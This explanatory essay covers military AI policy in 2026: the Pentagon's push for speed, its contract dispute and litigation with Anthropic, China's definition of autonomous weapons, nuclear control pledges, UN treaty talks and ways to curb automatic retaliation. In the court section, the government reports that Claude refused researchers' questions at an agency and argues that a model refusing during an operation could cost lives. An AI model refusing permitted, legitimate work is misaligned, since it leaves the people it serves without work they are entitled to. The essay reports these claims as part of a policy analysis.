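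The memo also rescinded a Biden administration national security memorandum on AI and its associated guidance, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). That guidance appears to include a 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle survived because Congress had separately endorsed human control of nuclear use in its defence act for 2025, but the framework's ban appears to have lasted less than two years, and no rival forced the change.

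The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users want. *China’s AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by CSET researchers, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand for a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay AI. In October he and the service secretaries discussed a new Autonomous Warfare Command, with a component in each service (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

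Most of this language concerns how soon troops receive AI, not how soon a weapon fires. The Pentagon could quickly give every staff a planning program and still let officers spend a day checking each plan. But testing is one cause of delay in fielding new weapons, so a department in a hurry may field them when they look useful but are still unreliable, which Horowitz considers the most dangerous period.

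### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon can change its own directive alone, but changing a contract requires the supplier's agreement. In early 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted on access for any lawful use. After the talks failed, he declared the company a supply chain risk in March, which allowed the Pentagon to bar it from defence contracts. The label had normally been used for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

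Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's condition because it objected to a company deciding which lawful operations its software could support. That objection did not depend on wanting such weapons immediately.

The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claiming on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* lists two uses that the company objects to, which are much narrower. Most battlefield management software advises people and would not count as a fully autonomous weapon.

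Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California rejected one, finding that it did not meet the law's terms and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person".

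The government told the appeals court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a possible military operation would break its terms. It argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court cited.

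Both sides were therefore arguing about reliability. The Pentagon feared that a model would refuse a legitimate order, while Anthropic feared that it would attack the wrong target. The appeals court did not have to decide whether fully autonomous weapons are acceptable.

Claude supported American operations against Iran even after the talks had failed, but in October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The company has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it (2026,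 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard against a race, even if the company wins in court. It limits only that company's products, and the Pentagon can buy from others. Other companies have also now seen what can happen to a supplier that refuses.

### China's definition and official statements

In 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A paper that it submitted to the UN talks in 2022 divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has all of these features:

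- It is lethal.
- It works without human control for the whole of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns by itself and develops abilities that people did not expect.

A weapon is "unacceptable" only if it has all of these characteristics. A swarm that chose and attacked every target by itself would fall outside the category if its operators could recall it, and so would a drone that nobody could recall if its software never changed after launch. China could support a ban on this category without giving up any weapon it is known to have.

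China's standard for acceptable weapons is stricter on paper, because it requires that the weapons always remain under human control and that people can suspend them at any time. This resembles keeping a person on the loop, but it has the same weakness as the arrangement Chen describes, in which the commander can recall his drones but cannot follow what they are doing.

At home, *PLA Daily* repeatedly says that commanders have the final say, as Lim's count shows. Xi nevertheless called in July 2026 for more unmanned and AI systems. The CSET researchers read thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years and found requests for drone swarms that identify, track and coordinate attacks on targets, as well as growing interest in software that helps commanders decide. They think the PLA might be tempted to use such software in place of its inexperienced officers, whereas American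 policy expects trained people to exercise judgment.

The documents show that China is buying the means to automate quickly. They do not prove that it is breaking its commitment, because a request for a swarm does not show whether a person will approve the swarm's attacks. China has no known public equivalent of Directive 3000.09, which names reviewers and includes a waiver that outsiders can at least criticise. China's commitment is therefore harder to test than the American one, and its leaders could abandon it with less notice.

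### Nuclear decisions and US–China talks

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge in 2022. The Lima statement is a single sentence with no definitions or inspections, and it does not bind Russia.

The commitment to human control of nuclear launches is nonetheless probably the firmest discussed here, because neither leader has much reason to break it. A president who let a program launch nuclear weapons would give up his most important power, and would face retaliation if the program launched them by mistake. Even if Xi learned that Washington had automated its launches, automating China's would not protect him from an American error. He would do better to hide more missiles, so that enough would survive an attack for him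 to wait for reliable information before retaliating.

The statement covers only the decision, so AI could still assess the warning, estimate the number of incoming missiles and recommend a response, leaving a president six minutes to accept or reject its conclusions. A pledge that also required confirmation from a second type of sensor, such as ground radar after a satellite alert, would protect the kind of check that stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. The statement also doesn't prevent automated conventional weapons from starting a crisis that forces a leader to make that decision.

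In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Neither restricts any weapon. The dialogue could still help in the high-cost version of the two-player game, in which each side holds back only if it trusts the other enough. For example, an American official might learn that Chinese officers are equally afraid of losing control of a swarm.

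### The UN weapons talks

In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China was among nine states that abstained. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* quotes a French researcher who calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity". By abstaining, China accepts no limits and avoids blame for blocking a treaty.

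The vote could not start negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention's 128 members, who decide by consensus, met for a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Russia delayed the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers, including campaign groups. Seven countries, among them Brazil and Austria, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

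The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. The conference's president told AFP that some countries had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

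The Geneva decision goes only slightly further than the group's previous task. It allows the group to write a whole instrument but again postpones the question of legal force. Since 2023 the group had been working on "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and in September Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reported that more than 70 states thought the group's draft was ready for negotiation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged to AP that others might see the glass as half empty (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

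The consensus rule gives Russia and the United States a veto, so some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention (Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026)). Governments used such a process to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

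Those withdrawals are the closest test of whether a weapons ban survives pressure from a rival. The five countries had joined a binding treaty and given up the mines, then withdrew when a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty appeared more likely to attack. Most other members stayed, and the treaty had helped reduce the trade in mines for decades. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might restrain many states, but it would probably be weakest along the borders where a flash war is most likely.

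The treaty that many states want would also allow much automation. The International Committee of the Red Cross seeks to prohibit weapons whose effects are unpredictable and weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the others. The Phalanx and interceptors that crash into attack drones could both be permitted. The proposed bans concern attacks on people, which are often less urgent, so obeying them might hinder an army less than the bans' opponents fear. But the bans would not cover the target lists in Gaza or Iran, where a person formally approved each attack.

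### Pauses, hotlines and limits on retaliation

Few of these commitments deal with speed itself. The most direct remedy is an agreed pause, modelled on the five-second halt that ended the fall in futures prices in 2010, but a pause in combat would have to be longer to give people time to decide. In the earlier example of a flash war, officers needed 30 seconds to read the first alerts, and heads of government waited ten minutes for a report. Five seconds would only be enough for a second sensor to check the alarm. A ten-minute pause would give people time to decide, but a dishonest enemy could use it to attack.

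Hotlines are also too slow to interrupt an exchange that is over in 30 seconds. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, after leaders in the Cuban missile crisis had waited hours for each other's messages. A hotline can still help leaders stop fighting that has already begun, or correct a false first account like the one Crowe gave after the Vincennes shot down the airliner. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

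Limits on automatic retaliation could work without the two sides talking to each other. A force could let its software shoot down incoming missiles but require a person's approval before it attacks the drones or ships that fired them. In the flash war example, B's software would have prepared to intercept a rocket that did not exist, but it would not have fired at A's drones, so A would have had no attack to respond to.

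Such a limit can help even if only one side adopts it. Suppose each side's software fires an average of 1.5 shots in reply to each shot by the other. One mistaken shot by B then leads to an average of 2.25 more shots by B in the next round (1.5 × 1.5) and about 58 in the fifth. If A alone limits its software to an average of 0.5 shots in reply, each shot by B leads to an average of only 0.75 more by B (0.5 × 1.5), so the rounds get smaller. The mistake then leads on average to four shots by B, including the first, and two by A.

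These numbers are invented, and real software might respond in large bursts instead of steady averages. The limit would also weaken A's response in the first seconds of a real attack. But A does not need to trust B, inspect its software or sign anything. The chain of reactions stops growing once *a* × *b* is below 1, so neither side has to give up automatic fire completely.

Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that states agree on rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That agreement set rules for how captains manoeuvred near each other's ships and banned simulated attacks. Programmers could write similar rules into uncrewed boats, such as turning away at a set distance. The boats would then behave predictably without anyone calling a hotline, though a government that wanted to provoke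 a fight could still break the rules.

### What a rival can check

During the Cold War, states could count each other's missile silos by satellite and send inspectors to measure missiles. Autonomy can't be checked this way because it has no physical size or shape. Altmann and Sauer point out that, with a change to a checkbox, a drone that needs approval for a strike today may not need it tomorrow.

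Reading the software would solve only part of this problem. A government that showed its targeting program to a rival would help the rival design decoys. An inspector would also need to know that the drone was running the approved program. The inspector could check this with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, but armies update their software often and could load another version after the inspection. Even if the program were the correct one, the inspector could not learn from it how carefully an officer reviewed each target before approving it.

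Inspectors can limit the dangers of autonomy without verifying it, by checking where weapons are, how many there are and how they behave. Behaviour sometimes also shows the degree of human control. If a drone keeps chasing a moving lorry after jamming has cut its radio link, no person is steering it by radio. But this evidence is available only once the drone is attacking, and it does not show whether a person chose the lorry beforehand.

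Other limits need little checking because a state would benefit from them even if its rival cheated. The examples below differ on both counts.

| Limit | What a rival could observe | Reason to keep it if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every drone strike | Very little | Fewer mistakes, where there is time to check |
| No armed swarms near a shared border | Large deployments, though small drones are easy to hide in lorries | Weak, since withdrawing alone may leave the border exposed |
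| Uncrewed boats keep their distance from foreign ships | Most close approaches | Fewer collisions and accidental fights |
| Software may stop missiles but not attack whoever fired them | How the force behaves in clashes | False alarms are less likely to spread |
| A person decides whether to use nuclear weapons | Very little | Leaders keep control of their own arsenal |

Campaigners most often ask for a commitment to require human approval of every strike. This commitment scores badly in the second column, so whether it holds depends mostly on the third. If an army finds that its officers catch many of the software's mistakes, it has a reason to keep them even against a faster enemy, but it would lose little by removing officers who approve everything they see.
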